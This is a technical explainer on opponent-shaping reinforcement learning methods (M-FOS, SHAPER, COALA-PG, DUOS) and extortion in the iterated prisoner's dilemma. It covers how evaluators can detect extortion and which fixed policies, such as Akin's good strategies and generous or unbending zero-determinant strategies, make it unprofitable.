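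If f is the opponent's learning rule, training maximises the expected sum of V(θ_t, ω_t) over the lifetime, where ω_{t+1} = f(θ_t, ω_t). This doesn't require knowing f, because the opponent's learning is part of the agent's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning method will work. If a generous match now makes the opponent more cooperative ten matches later, the objective includes the later gain.

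The researchers tried two such methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. PPO is a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the most successful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers trained a separate meta-policy against each opponent and calculated expected payoffs exactly, without sampling individual moves.

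One of the opponents, M-MAML, learns a good starting policy in advance and then updates naively. The table gives average payoffs on the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, with M-FOS first in each pair.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.75 / −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

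The paper's main results include only the better of the two training methods, PPO and a genetic algorithm, for each opponent, which hides a large difference between them. When trained with PPO, M-FOS split the payoff almost equally with LOLA. It learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm, which is consistent with the warning about global search. An agent that resists exploitation by an opponent trained with one algorithm may therefore still be exploited by an opponent trained with another.

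The clearest case of extortion was against an opponent that played almost optimally. Lu and colleagues let this opponent see the policy M-FOS had chosen for the next match and run a thousand steps of gradient ascent to find its best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, well above the −1 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The two players' possible payoffs under its policy lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under a ZD extortion strategy.

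The score also fits Press and Dyson's formulas. On this scale, an exact extortion strategy with χ = 3 earns −0.71 against a full cooperator and leaves the cooperator with −1.57. A modest extortion factor is therefore enough to explain the score, though the match doesn't prove that M-FOS had settled on χ = 3.

### Why the naive learner fell below mutual defection

No fixed extortion strategy can produce the naive learner's payoff of −2.14. On the 0/−1/−2/−3 scale, the two players' payoffs in any round add up to at least −4. If an extortioner held its opponent below −2, the relation it enforces would put its own payoff even further below −2, and the total would be less than −4, which is impossible.

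M-FOS gets around this limit by changing its policy between matches. In the lifetime that Lu and colleagues examined, it first played tit-for-tat until the learner had become fairly cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. When M-FOS defects in a match, a learner that is still cooperating gets close to −3. The learner's gradient then points towards defection, but one update moves it only part of the way. By the next match, M-FOS has returned to the extortion-like policy, which again rewards cooperation, so the learner's next update moves it back towards cooperation.

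If M-FOS alternated between always defecting and extortion with χ = 3, and the learner was too slow to react and always cooperated, M-FOS would average −0.36 and the learner −2.29. The real learner cooperated a little less after each defection, so the actual scores were less extreme.

In this game, a player cannot average more than −0.5 if its opponent averages at least −2, whatever policies they use. M-FOS averaged −0.51 over the whole lifetime, including the opening matches, when it was still encouraging the learner to cooperate. The −0.5 limit did not apply to M-FOS because its opponent averaged less than −2, and M-FOS would have earned more against a slower learner.

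Matching pennies offers nothing to extort, so it isolates the effect of the learner's delay. M-FOS won 0.20 points a round from a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it into predictable play, then changing its own play before the learner adapted. LOLA won only 0.02 because it drifted towards the equilibrium, where neither player can be exploited.

These results suggest that whether training leads to extortion or exploitation depends on how quickly the opponent adapts. An opponent that responds perfectly to each new policy leaves no delay to exploit, so the agent does best by choosing terms the opponent will accept. Against a slower opponent, the agent can earn more by changing the terms before the opponent adapts.

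### Acting without seeing the opponent's policy

In these experiments, M-FOS takes the opponent's policy as direct input, which is practical when the policy is five probabilities but not when it is thousands of network weights. Lu and colleagues therefore built a second version for Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. One recurrent network (one with a memory it updates at every step) processed the last match and passed a summary to another, which chose the moves. This agent earned 44.26 against a PPO learner, which got −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other earned 4.25 each.

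Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merged the two networks into a single recurrent policy. Their method, SHAPER, keeps the policy's memory from one match to the next and clears it only at the end of a lifetime. Within a match, this memory lets the agent respond to the opponent's moves, as tit-for-tat does. Across matches, it holds evidence of how the opponent is learning, so the agent can tell when to change its approach. Without memory across matches, an agent would have to play the same policy throughout the lifetime, and the opponent could eventually learn the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, such an agent could do no better than play at random.

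Learners usually update from a batch of matches played in parallel, which creates a difficulty for SHAPER. Each copy of the agent sees only one match in the batch, although the opponent learns from all of them. SHAPER therefore mixes each copy's memory h with the average over all copies:

h_new = λ · mean(h) + (1 − λ) · h.

Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER rarely needed this step in typical settings, although it helped M-FOS in some games.

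SHAPER learns through evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's weights, play whole lifetimes with each variant and shift the weights towards the variants that earned most. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.44 per match and the naive learner earned 21.49, while in baselines with only naive learners, each agent earned less than 7. When the shaping agent was M-FOS, also trained with evolution strategies, it earned 15.49 and the naive learner earned 23.88. Steering another agent's learning can thus benefit both agents, but the agent doing the steering does not always earn more than the other.

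Coin Game is a poor test of whether an agent can track an opponent's learning. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory across matches, earned 5.44 per match there, more than SHAPER's 4.63. Khan and colleagues concluded that the game has flaws that let simple strategies succeed.

### Correcting the gradient for learners that use batches

Policy gradients did much worse than evolution strategies in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, where M-FOS trained by reinforcement learning earned only 7.42. Meulemans and colleagues traced a similar failure to how M-FOS assigns credit to individual moves, and derived a corrected method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients).

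Suppose the opponent plays B matches in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. A move by the agent in one of these matches affects its payoff in two ways. It changes the rest of that match, and, through the opponent's update, it slightly changes every later match in all B copies of the game. The quantity to maximise is the agent's average payoff over the B copies. The correct gradient adds up, over every move in every copy, the gradient of the move's log-probability multiplied by

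(1/B) × [payoff in the rest of this match] + (1/B) × [payoff in all later matches, summed over the B copies].

The M-FOS rule omits the first 1/B, so it counts the agent's immediate payoff in full but averages the later payoffs over the copies. This gives the immediate payoff B times too much weight.

For example, suppose that a defection gains the agent 1 point at once but loses it 1.6 points later if the learner updates from that match alone, so defecting is a bad move. If the learner instead averages over 16 matches, the later loss shrinks to about 0.1 points in each match. The immediate gain occurs in only one of the 16, so it averages about 0.06 points per match, and defecting is still a bad move. The M-FOS rule compares the full 1 point with the 0.1 and therefore reinforces defection, an error that grows with batch size.

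Treating each copy as a separate lifetime isn't enough either, because it averages over the copies instead of adding over them and ignores how a move in one copy affects the others. Meulemans and colleagues tested this approach and found that it performed just like the M-FOS rule.

The correction matters when an agent has to learn from experience. It does not cast doubt on M-FOS's scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because Lu and colleagues calculated those payoffs exactly instead of using batches of sampled play. To compare the two rules fairly, Meulemans and colleagues gave both the same recurrent network. They had to reconstruct the M-FOS rule from its published code because the M-FOS paper did not specify how to handle batches.

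#### Extorting naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues first studied agents that kept a single memory-one policy for the whole lifetime, using exact gradients through every update the naive learner made. The agents learned to extort, and their cooperation probabilities fit Press and Dyson's formulas much more closely than those of random policies do.

The agents learned extortion even when they started out always defecting. At that starting point, a small change to an agent's strategy affects its lifetime payoff only if it changes one of the four cooperation probabilities, the probability of cooperating after the agent has defected and the opponent has cooperated. Raising that probability rewards the learning opponent for cooperating. Press and Dyson's extortioner uses the same response to draw a constant defector out of mutual defection.

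The researchers then trained recurrent agents on sampled play. Each lifetime had 20 matches of 10 rounds, and the learners updated from batches of 16. An agent trained with COALA-PG lowered the naive learner's defection rate early in the lifetime and exploited its cooperation towards the end. An agent trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

Meulemans and colleagues call both sets of results extortion, but the behaviour is different. An agent confined to one policy per lifetime had to offer terms that the learner would keep accepting. The recurrent agent could build up cooperation and then betray it shortly before the lifetime ended, when the learner had little time to respond.

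#### Unequal work in CleanUp-lite

CleanUp-lite extends the test to a game in which cooperation takes many steps. Two players share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. They earn a point for each apple they pick, but dirt builds up in the river, and apples stop growing once three cells are dirty. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the other. Either player can also zap the other, freezing it for five steps.

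Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners got the learners to zap less often and do more of the cleaning. The river was cleaner and there were more apples. The COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with other methods, and the naive learners earned more against them than against those other agents. The cleaning was divided unequally, but the gap in cleaning time was smaller than with the baseline agents.

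This combination of higher payoffs for both and more work for one resembles extortion, but it doesn't show that the players' gains follow a fixed ratio. Meulemans and colleagues describe the behaviour as exploitation, but the learner was better off with the agent that steered it than with agents that failed to establish cooperation.

### Learning the update rule itself

In SHAPER and COALA-PG, the same network chooses the moves and determines how the agent adapts. Lee and colleagues separated the two tasks. Their method, DUOS (discovered update rule for opponent shaping), trains one network as a learning rule that updates a second network, which holds the agent's policy.

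The agent starts each lifetime with a random memory-one policy. This policy has five states, which are the start of the match and the four possible outcomes of a round. After each match, the learning rule receives four figures for each state: the share of rounds spent there, how often the opponent cooperated, the agent's own probability of cooperating and its average reward. The rule also receives the agent's payoff matrix and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It then changes the log-odds of cooperating in each state (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating) by at most 1 in either direction, so one update can raise a 50 per cent chance of cooperating to at most 73 per cent.

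To train the rule, Lee and colleagues added random noise to these changes and ran each lifetime four times from the same starting policies. They then reinforced changes that led to higher payoffs in later matches than the other three runs achieved. This avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning, where small errors can grow rapidly over many updates. The training opponents included naive learners and copies of the agent, and a later stage added opponents trained to exploit it. The rule was trained only to raise the agent's own payoff over a lifetime, except in self-play, where both copies received credit for their average payoff.

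Against a naive learner, on the 5/3/1/0 scale, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round over 50 matches. The learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection. By the last match DUOS was scoring 4.39 a round, above the 4.33 limit for any fixed extortion strategy, however large its χ. DUOS had reached the same kind of exploitation as M-FOS. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy frozen, most of the advantage disappeared.

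Their tournament also put the other methods against the same naive learner, which allows a direct comparison.

| Agent | Agent earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA, with an estimate of the opponent's policy | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG, as reconstructed by Lee and colleagues | 2.02 | 1.93 |

LOLA, which looks one update ahead, came close to an even split, whereas the three highest-scoring agents had all trained for payoffs over whole lifetimes. COALA-PG had also trained this way but scored low. Its score is weak evidence about the original method, which has no released code, because the reconstruction had trained on shorter lifetimes against a different kind of naive learner. SHAPER's score may also be somewhat low, because the tournament version narrowly failed a check against the original results.

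DUOS learned to shape its opponents in some games but not in Coin Game, where it used a simpler form of the rule that could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient step. The trained rule left these steps almost unchanged, so the agent behaved like a plain learner and lost to both M-FOS and SHAPER. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited form of the rule.

### What each method needs to know

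Newer methods need less information about the opponent during play. LOLA differentiates the opponent's payoff, so it requires that payoff as well as the opponent's policy and learning rule. If the policy is hidden, LOLA can estimate it from the opponent's past moves, with some loss of accuracy. In Foerster and colleagues' test on Coin Game, pairs of LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

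| Method | Needed during play | Needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The opponent's policy or an estimate of it, its payoffs, and an assumed learning rule and step size | No separate training |
| M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | The opponent's policy from the last match | Repeated lifetimes against the learner |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | The state of the game and both players' rewards | Repeated lifetimes against the learner |
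| SHAPER | The agent's own observations, including the opponent's moves | Repeated lifetimes against learners |
| COALA-PG | The agent's own observations, including the opponent's moves | Repeated lifetimes, and knowledge of which matches feed each of the learner's updates |
| DUOS, prisoner's dilemma | Both players' moves, and the agent's own rewards and payoff matrix | Repeated lifetimes, and the opponents' policies to calculate payoffs |

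Hiding an agent's parameters is therefore not enough to protect it, since SHAPER and DUOS can exploit a naive learner using only what they observe in play. The training an attacker needs is a greater obstacle. To train M-FOS for their tournament, Lee and colleagues ran 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes each, about 4.2 million in total, and reset the opposing learner for every lifetime. No real opponent would allow that, so an attacker has to practise on simulated opponents.

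The simulation doesn't have to match the victim exactly. DUOS held the tournament's naive learner below the mutual-defection payoff, even though that learner's steps were at least two and a half times as large as those of any naive learner DUOS had trained against.

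## How to tell whether an agent is extorting

Training an agent to maximise its payoff over a whole lifetime can produce a fixed extortion strategy, exploitation through well-timed changes of policy, or steady cooperation with copies of itself. The training method doesn't show which of these will result, so an evaluator has to test how the agent plays. Scores are usually the first evidence available, but they are a poor guide by themselves. The evaluator can also plot both players' payoffs, compare the agent's policy with the extortion formulas, and freeze the policy to see whether a learning opponent still gives in.

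### Margins and total scores

Lee and colleagues point out that a player who beats its partner by 2.10 points to 1.30 a round scores less than one who cooperates with its partner for 3.00 each. Over a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, the winner collects 2,100 points and each cooperator collects 3,000.

A single result cannot show extortion, because extortion requires the ratio of the players' gains above mutual defection to stay the same when the opponent plays differently. Here the winner gains 1.10 and the loser 0.30, a ratio of 3.7. That could be an extortion factor, but almost any pair of scores above the mutual defection payoff of 1 gives some ratio.

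Two agents can earn nearly equal scores even when both are trying to extort. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, M-FOS and M-FOS-H each earned more than 3 points a round against a naive learner. M-FOS-H is a variant that sees the moves of the last match instead of the opponent's policy. When the two played each other, they earned 1.05 and 1.04 points a round because neither gave in.

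In some games, a large margin over the opponent is a sign of poor play. In Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, but if one hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can only finish ahead by giving up the best joint outcome. DUOS out-earned all six of its opponents in this game but came fifth of seven on total score.

### Plotting both players' payoffs

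To see whether the ratio holds, the evaluator fixes the agent's policy, pairs it with many different opponents and plots the agent's payoff (vertical axis) against the opponent's (horizontal axis). Under an extortion strategy, every point lies on a line that starts at the mutual-defection payoffs and has slope χ, whereas most other policies give scattered points. The χ = 3 policy constructed earlier, for example, gives (1, 1) against a constant defector, (1.52, 2.56) against a random player and (1.91, 3.73) against a full cooperator.

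Besides checking for a straight line with a slope above one, the evaluator needs to check where the line meets the diagonal of equal payoffs, because generous ZD strategies also produce such a line. The generous strategy ZD-GTFT-2, for example, enforces s_X − 3 = 2(s_Y − 3), so its line has a slope of 2 but passes through mutual cooperation at (3, 3). Everywhere below that point, the generous player earns less than its opponent. Tit-for-tat's line is the diagonal itself, an equalizer's is vertical, and a constant defector's has a negative slope and runs from (1, 1) to (0, 5).

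Lu and colleagues used such a plot to show that M-FOS extorts a best-responding opponent. When they plotted its policies at several points in a lifetime against a naive learner, the plots differed. Depending on the match, a single plot could have made M-FOS look like a fair player, an extortioner or a plain defector, so an agent that changes its policy needs a plot for each of several matches.

The choice of test opponents also depends on the agent's memory. If the agent has a fixed memory-one policy, Press and Dyson's theorem guarantees that memory-one opponents can produce every pair of payoffs possible against it. There is no such guarantee for an agent with a longer memory, which may behave quite differently against an opponent outside the test set.

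### Fitting the policy to the extortion formulas

A policy can also be checked against the algebra. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, a memory-one policy is extortionate if it meets three conditions:

- p₄ = 0
- p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3
- p₂ + p₃ < 1

The last condition means that an extortioner's two probabilities of cooperating after the players made different moves average less than one half. Trained agents will rarely satisfy the equations exactly, and probabilities estimated from a record of play contain sampling error. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how far a policy is from the nearest one that satisfies the equations.

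Their method has four steps.

1. Count how often the agent cooperated after CC, CD, DC and DD, which gives estimates of p₁ to p₄.
2. Write these as (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), the form used in Press and Dyson's derivation.
3. Find the numbers α and β that bring α(2, −1, 4, 0) + β(2, 4, −1, 0) as close as possible to those four values. The two lists are the agent's and the opponent's gains above mutual defection after each outcome.
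4. Calculate χ = −β/α, and add up the squared differences that remain to get the error.

An error near zero together with a χ above 1 points to extortion. Step 1 requires only a record of moves, so the method also works on agents with long memories, but for those agents the result describes only how they played in that match.

Knight and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with 20 rounds between ZD-Extort-2, whose true policy is (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), and an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The observed frequencies were (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0), which fail the exact test because p₁ should be 0.72 given the other frequencies. The fit gives a χ of 1.94, close to the true value of 2, with an error of about 0.04.

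The main measurements used matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times. The results below show why both the match length and the number of repeats matter to an evaluator.

| Strategy | Fitted χ | Error | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD-Extort3 | 3.00 | 0.000 | Extorts with χ = 3 |
| Joss | 1.24 | 0.001 | Plays tit-for-tat, but answers one cooperation in ten with defection |
| ZD-SET-2 | 2.40 | 0.066 | Holds every opponent's payoff at 2 |
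| ZD-GTFT-2 | 0.89 | 0.066 | Takes the larger share of any loss from mutual cooperation |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 16.00 | 1.235 | Repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one |
| Always defect | −2.89 | 0.059 | Never cooperates |

Win-stay-lose-shift has by far the largest χ, but its error is too high for that value to be meaningful. Always defecting has a low error, which is exactly zero on the 2/1/0/−1 scale, but its negative χ rules out extortion. A test for extortion must therefore check χ as well as the error.

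ZD-SET-2 is harder to classify because it is an equalizer, yet its fitted χ is well above 1 and its error is about the same as that of always defecting. Knight and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for the error but do not propose a value, and a loose threshold would misclassify this strategy as an extortioner. A payoff plot shows that it is an equalizer, because the line is vertical.

Joss is a modified tit-for-tat from Axelrod's first tournament, three decades before Press and Dyson's paper. Its occasional unprovoked defections make it almost an exact extortion strategy with a small χ, so a strategy can be extortionate even if its designer didn't intend it to be.

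#### When the victim always cooperates

The method is less reliable when some outcomes never occur. Against an opponent that always cooperates, for example, CD and DD are impossible, so the record contains no information about p₂ or p₄. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall rate of cooperation, which can hide extortion.

ZD-Extort-2, for example, cooperates with a full cooperator in 3/4 of rounds. Filling both gaps with 3/4 turns its policy into (8/9, 3/4, 1/3, 3/4), for which the fit gives a χ of 1.22 and an error of 0.58. The method is therefore least reliable when the victim always cooperates. This may also explain why ZD-Extort-2 had a high error in a few pairings, although its average was only 0.019.

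If the evaluator can read the agent's probabilities directly, this problem does not arise. Otherwise, Knight and colleagues suggest measuring the agent in an environment with enough noise for all four outcomes to occur.

#### Selective extortion among 204 strategies

Knight and colleagues applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies. In the table, a strategy wins a match if it scores more than its opponent.

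| Strategy | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Points per round | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 23% | 9% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 16% | 2.64 | 69 |
| ZD-Extort-2 | 85% | 65% | 1.82 | 200 |
| Always defect | 93% | 80% | 1.81 | 203 |

The top-ranked strategies were trained to maximise their scores. They had high errors against one another, which means they were not extorting, and lower errors against strategies near the bottom of the ranking. Knight and colleagues conclude that the best strategies extort weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones.

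There is good evidence that these strategies adapt to their opponents, but a low error does not always indicate extortion. The bottom five strategies include three ZD extortioners and the constant defector, all of which are hard to exploit. The leaders spent much of their time in mutual defection against the lowest-ranked strategies, which also gives a low error but looks more like self-defence.

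Averaging over opponents can hide extortion. The winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, had a median χ of 0.06 and an average error of 1.06, much like a strategy that always cooperates. An evaluator who relied on these figures would miss an agent that extorts only a minority of its opponents. Evaluators should therefore include some weak opponents and report χ, the error and both payoffs separately for each opponent.

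#### Learned policies compared with random ones

Meulemans and colleagues ran a similar fit on 64 memory-one policies trained against naive learners and on 64 random policies. They found the χ and scale parameter φ that brought Press and Dyson's formulas closest to each policy. The formulas fitted the learned policies well but the random ones badly.

They did not expect an exact fit, because the formulas assume an endless match without discounting. The agents' payoffs were discounted, and the training objective included everything an agent earned while its opponent was still learning.

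Fitting better than a random policy is weak evidence of extortion, however. On the 2/1/0/−1 scale that Meulemans and colleagues used, a uniformly random policy has an average squared error of at least 0.5. p₄ alone contributes ⅓, because extortion requires p₄ to be 0 and the average of p₄² is ⅓. An agent that has only learned not to cooperate after mutual defection has therefore removed much of the error. Tit-for-tat would fit perfectly, with a χ of 1. The evidence for extortion is the close fit combined with the unfair payoffs that the naive learners accepted.

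### Freezing the agent's policy

Plots and fits describe a policy at one moment, so they can miss pressure that an agent applies by changing its policy. To test for this, Lee and colleagues replayed DUOS's lifetimes against the naive learner, but used the policy DUOS had reached in the last of its 50 matches and held it fixed from the first match onwards. The learner was the same and started from the same policy as in the original lifetimes.

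| | DUOS changes its policy | Final policy frozen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's points per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's points per round over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's points per round over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

In the last match, DUOS's policy was identical in both conditions, yet it earned more than three times as much in the original lifetimes because DUOS's earlier policies had taught the learner to cooperate. The final policy took advantage of that cooperation but could not have produced it. The effect was consistent, with cooperation falling in all five independently trained versions of DUOS.

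Anyone who inspected only the final policy would therefore have been reassured, because they would have seen an agent that gives a learner little reason to cooperate and earns little more than the payoff for mutual defection. The agent did harm by changing policies faster than the learner could adapt. That harm depended on the order of the policies, which no test of a single policy can detect.

The same test can also show that the pressure does come from a fixed policy. It showed this for the LOLA policy that Meulemans and colleagues trained to look 20 updates ahead and then froze.

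If the learner stops cooperating, that does not rule out extortion. An agent can build up cooperation for most of a lifetime and then betray it, so the policy in the last match may not be typical. Freezing policies from several earlier matches as well helps to check for this. A frozen policy may also be close to extortion and still fail to get the learner to cooperate, as happened with most learners facing Mirani and McAvoy's near-extortionate policy. Plotting and fitting each frozen policy helps to distinguish such cases from policies that make no extortionate demand.

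Freezing the network's weights is not enough for a recurrent agent such as SHAPER, because the agent also adapts through its memory. An equivalent test would save the memory at the start of a late match and restore that copy before every match of the replay. The agent could still respond to moves within a match, but not adjust to the learner's progress from one match to the next.

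## Choosing a fixed policy that makes extortion unprofitable

No opponent can steer an agent that does not adapt during play. Unlike the naive learners that Meulemans and colleagues studied, an agent with a fixed policy makes no updates for an opponent to influence and leaves no delay to exploit. Even the most sophisticated opponent can therefore do no better than play the most profitable reply to that policy.

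The designer needs a fixed policy against which an opponent earns the most by cooperating fully on equal terms. Commitment alone is not enough, because always cooperating is also a fixed policy, and an opponent can exploit it.

### Always defecting and tit-for-tat

Always defecting resists extortion but gives up cooperation with everyone. Tit-for-tat keeps both players' long-run payoffs equal, so an opponent can reach the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 only by cooperating fully.

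As a defence, tit-for-tat has the drawback that it doesn't reward an extortioner for becoming slightly fairer. An extortioner earns 1 against it whether χ is 10, 3 or 1.1, and earns 3 only when χ is exactly 1. An opponent that lowers its demand in small steps therefore earns no more along the way and has no reason to continue.

### Akin's good strategies

In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) described the policies that make full cooperation the opponent's best reply. He calls a memory-one policy good if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and an opponent can average 3 or more only when both players average exactly 3. This guarantee holds against opponents with any length of memory.

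A short calculation shows which policies qualify. Let v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run frequencies of CD, DC and DD, with the defender's move first. The defender must switch to defection as often as it switches back, and p₁ = 1, so (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Compared with mutual cooperation, the opponent gains 2 points in a CD round, loses 3 in a DC round and loses 2 in a DD round. Substituting for v₂ gives

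opponent's payoff − 3 = [2p₃/(1 − p₂) − 3]·v₃ + [2p₄/(1 − p₂) − 2]·v₄.

The policy is good if both brackets are negative, which means p₃ < 1.5(1 − p₂) and p₄ < 1 − p₂.

Tit-for-tat passes this test, but win-stay-lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), narrowly fails because p₄ equals 1 − p₂. Against a constant defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, while win-stay-lose-shift averages 0.5. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) classifies win-stay-lose-shift as good, but it uses payoffs for which mutual defection is relatively worse.

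A good strategy can be harsh. Grim, the policy (1, 0, 0, 0), never cooperates again after a single defection. Akin notes that if an opponent defects once and then always cooperates, it gets the sucker's payoff forever while Grim gets the temptation payoff.

### Generous ZD strategies and a worked example

Stewart and Plotkin showed that the good ZD strategies are the generous ones, with tit-for-tat as the limiting case. A generous strategy keeps its own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at a fixed multiple of the opponent's shortfall. Akin recommends such a strategy against extortion because the extortioner gets 3 if it cooperates fully and less than 3 otherwise.

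Suppose the defender plays (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which is the ZD-GTFT-2 strategy from the discussion of payoff plots. This policy enforces

3 − own payoff = 2 × (3 − opponent's payoff).

An extortioner enforces its own relation, in which its gain above 1 is χ times the defender's. Both relations hold only where the two lines cross, so the extortioner earns

1 + 2χ/(2χ − 1)

and the defender earns 1 + 2/(2χ − 1). The extortioner's payoff is 3.0 at χ = 1 and 2.2 at χ = 3, and approaches 2.0 as χ grows. A fair split is therefore its best offer, and every small step towards fairness pays.

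The Markov chain gives the same figures for χ = 3, where the extortioner plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The table lists the outcomes over 3,975 rounds, which makes every count a whole number.

| Outcome, extortioner's move first | Rounds | Outcome of the round before |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 819 | CC 693, CD 98, DC 28 |
| CD | 196 | DC 196 |
| DC | 832 | CC 126, CD 98, DC 76, DD 532 |
| DD | 2,128 | DC 532, DD 1,596 |

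The frequencies are stable because each outcome occurs in as many rounds as it precedes. For example, CC occurs in 819 rounds and is the previous outcome in 693 + 126 = 819 rounds. The extortioner averages (819 × 3 + 832 × 5 + 2,128)/3,975 = 2.2, and the defender averages (819 × 3 + 196 × 5 + 2,128)/3,975 = 1.4.

#### How generous to be

The multiple of 2 is a design choice. Akin's formulas give a family of policies of the form (1, g, 1, 2g), where g ranges from 0 for tit-for-tat to 1/3 for an equalizer that gives every opponent exactly 3. After one accidental defection, two copies of a policy take an average of 1/g rounds to return to mutual cooperation, as listed in the last column of the table.

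| Defender's shortfall as a multiple of the opponent's | g | χ = 3 extortioner earns | Constant defector earns | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No recovery |
| 1.5 | 1/13 | 1.86 | 1.57 | 13 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 2.20 | 1.89 | 8 |
| 3 | 2/11 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 5.5 |
| No limit (equalizer) | 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

A more generous policy recovers from mistakes faster but penalizes extortion less. At the equalizer extreme, there is no penalty because the opponent earns 3 whatever it does.

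### Unbending strategies

Akin's test concerns the opponent's best reply overall. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked specifically at how an extortioner's payoff changes as it raises its demand. They call a fixed memory-one policy unbending if it meets two conditions against every extortion strategy:

1. Neither player's payoff depends on φ, the scale parameter that sets how quickly the extortioner reacts.
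2. The extortioner's payoff falls as χ rises.

The first condition is needed because φ affects the payoffs against many opponents, even though it never changes the ratio of the gains. Without this condition, an extortioner could keep the same demand and tune φ to recover some of its losses.

Chen and Fu found four classes of policy that can meet the first condition. The defender's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are q₁ to q₄, where the first letter of each pair is the defender's own move.

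| Class | Form | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | q₁ = 1 and q₃ = 0 | Includes the machine-optimised strategy PSO Gambler |
| B | q₂ = q₃ = 0 | Has unbending members only if T + S < 2P |
| C | q₁ = q₂ = q₃ | Has the strategy "willing", (1, 1, 1, 0), on its boundary |
| D | q₄ = 1 − 3q₁ + 2(q₂ + q₃), with payoffs of 5/3/1/0 | Consists of the ZD strategies with a baseline above mutual defection |

The second condition narrows each class. In class A on the 2/1/0/−1 scale, for instance, q₂ must exceed 1/5, so the defender has to forgive more than one defection in five. If q₂ is 1/2, q₄ can be at most 1/4.

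#### When win-stay-lose-shift qualifies

Win-stay-lose-shift is unbending only if T + S < 2P, meaning that two players who take turns defecting earn less than two who always defect. None of the three common payoff scales meets this condition.

Against an extortioner, win-stay-lose-shift never sustains mutual cooperation. DC and DD (extortioner's move first) occur equally often, and with payoffs of 5/3/1/0, CD occurs (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1) times as often as either. This fraction shrinks as χ grows, so a greedier extortioner gets the sucker's payoff less often and its average rises from 2 towards 2.67.

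The result reverses in Chen and Fu's more adversarial example, where T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. The extortioner's payoff falls from −0.33 to −0.52 as χ rises from just above 1 to 3. At χ = 3, win-stay-lose-shift gets −0.17, which is also more than the extortioner gets.

#### An unbending strategy can still be unfair

An unbending policy is not necessarily good or restrained, because class D includes ZD strategies with baselines between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For example, (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8) has a baseline of 2 and keeps its own gain above that baseline at twice the opponent's. An extortioner does best against it by lowering χ towards 1, as the definition requires, but then earns only 2. Two copies of the policy also earn 2 each instead of 3. Against a full cooperator, the policy earns 3.25 while the cooperator earns 2.625, which is a milder form of the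 unfairness it is supposed to prevent. A designer who chooses from class D should therefore set the baseline at 3, which gives a generous strategy.

#### Steering an opponent that learns

An extortioner may be able to change its whole policy, not only χ. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) studied learners that respond only to the opponent's last move and follow the gradient of their own payoff. In the version of the game they used, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. If b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62, cooperating after every cooperation is always the most profitable policy against a class A defender.

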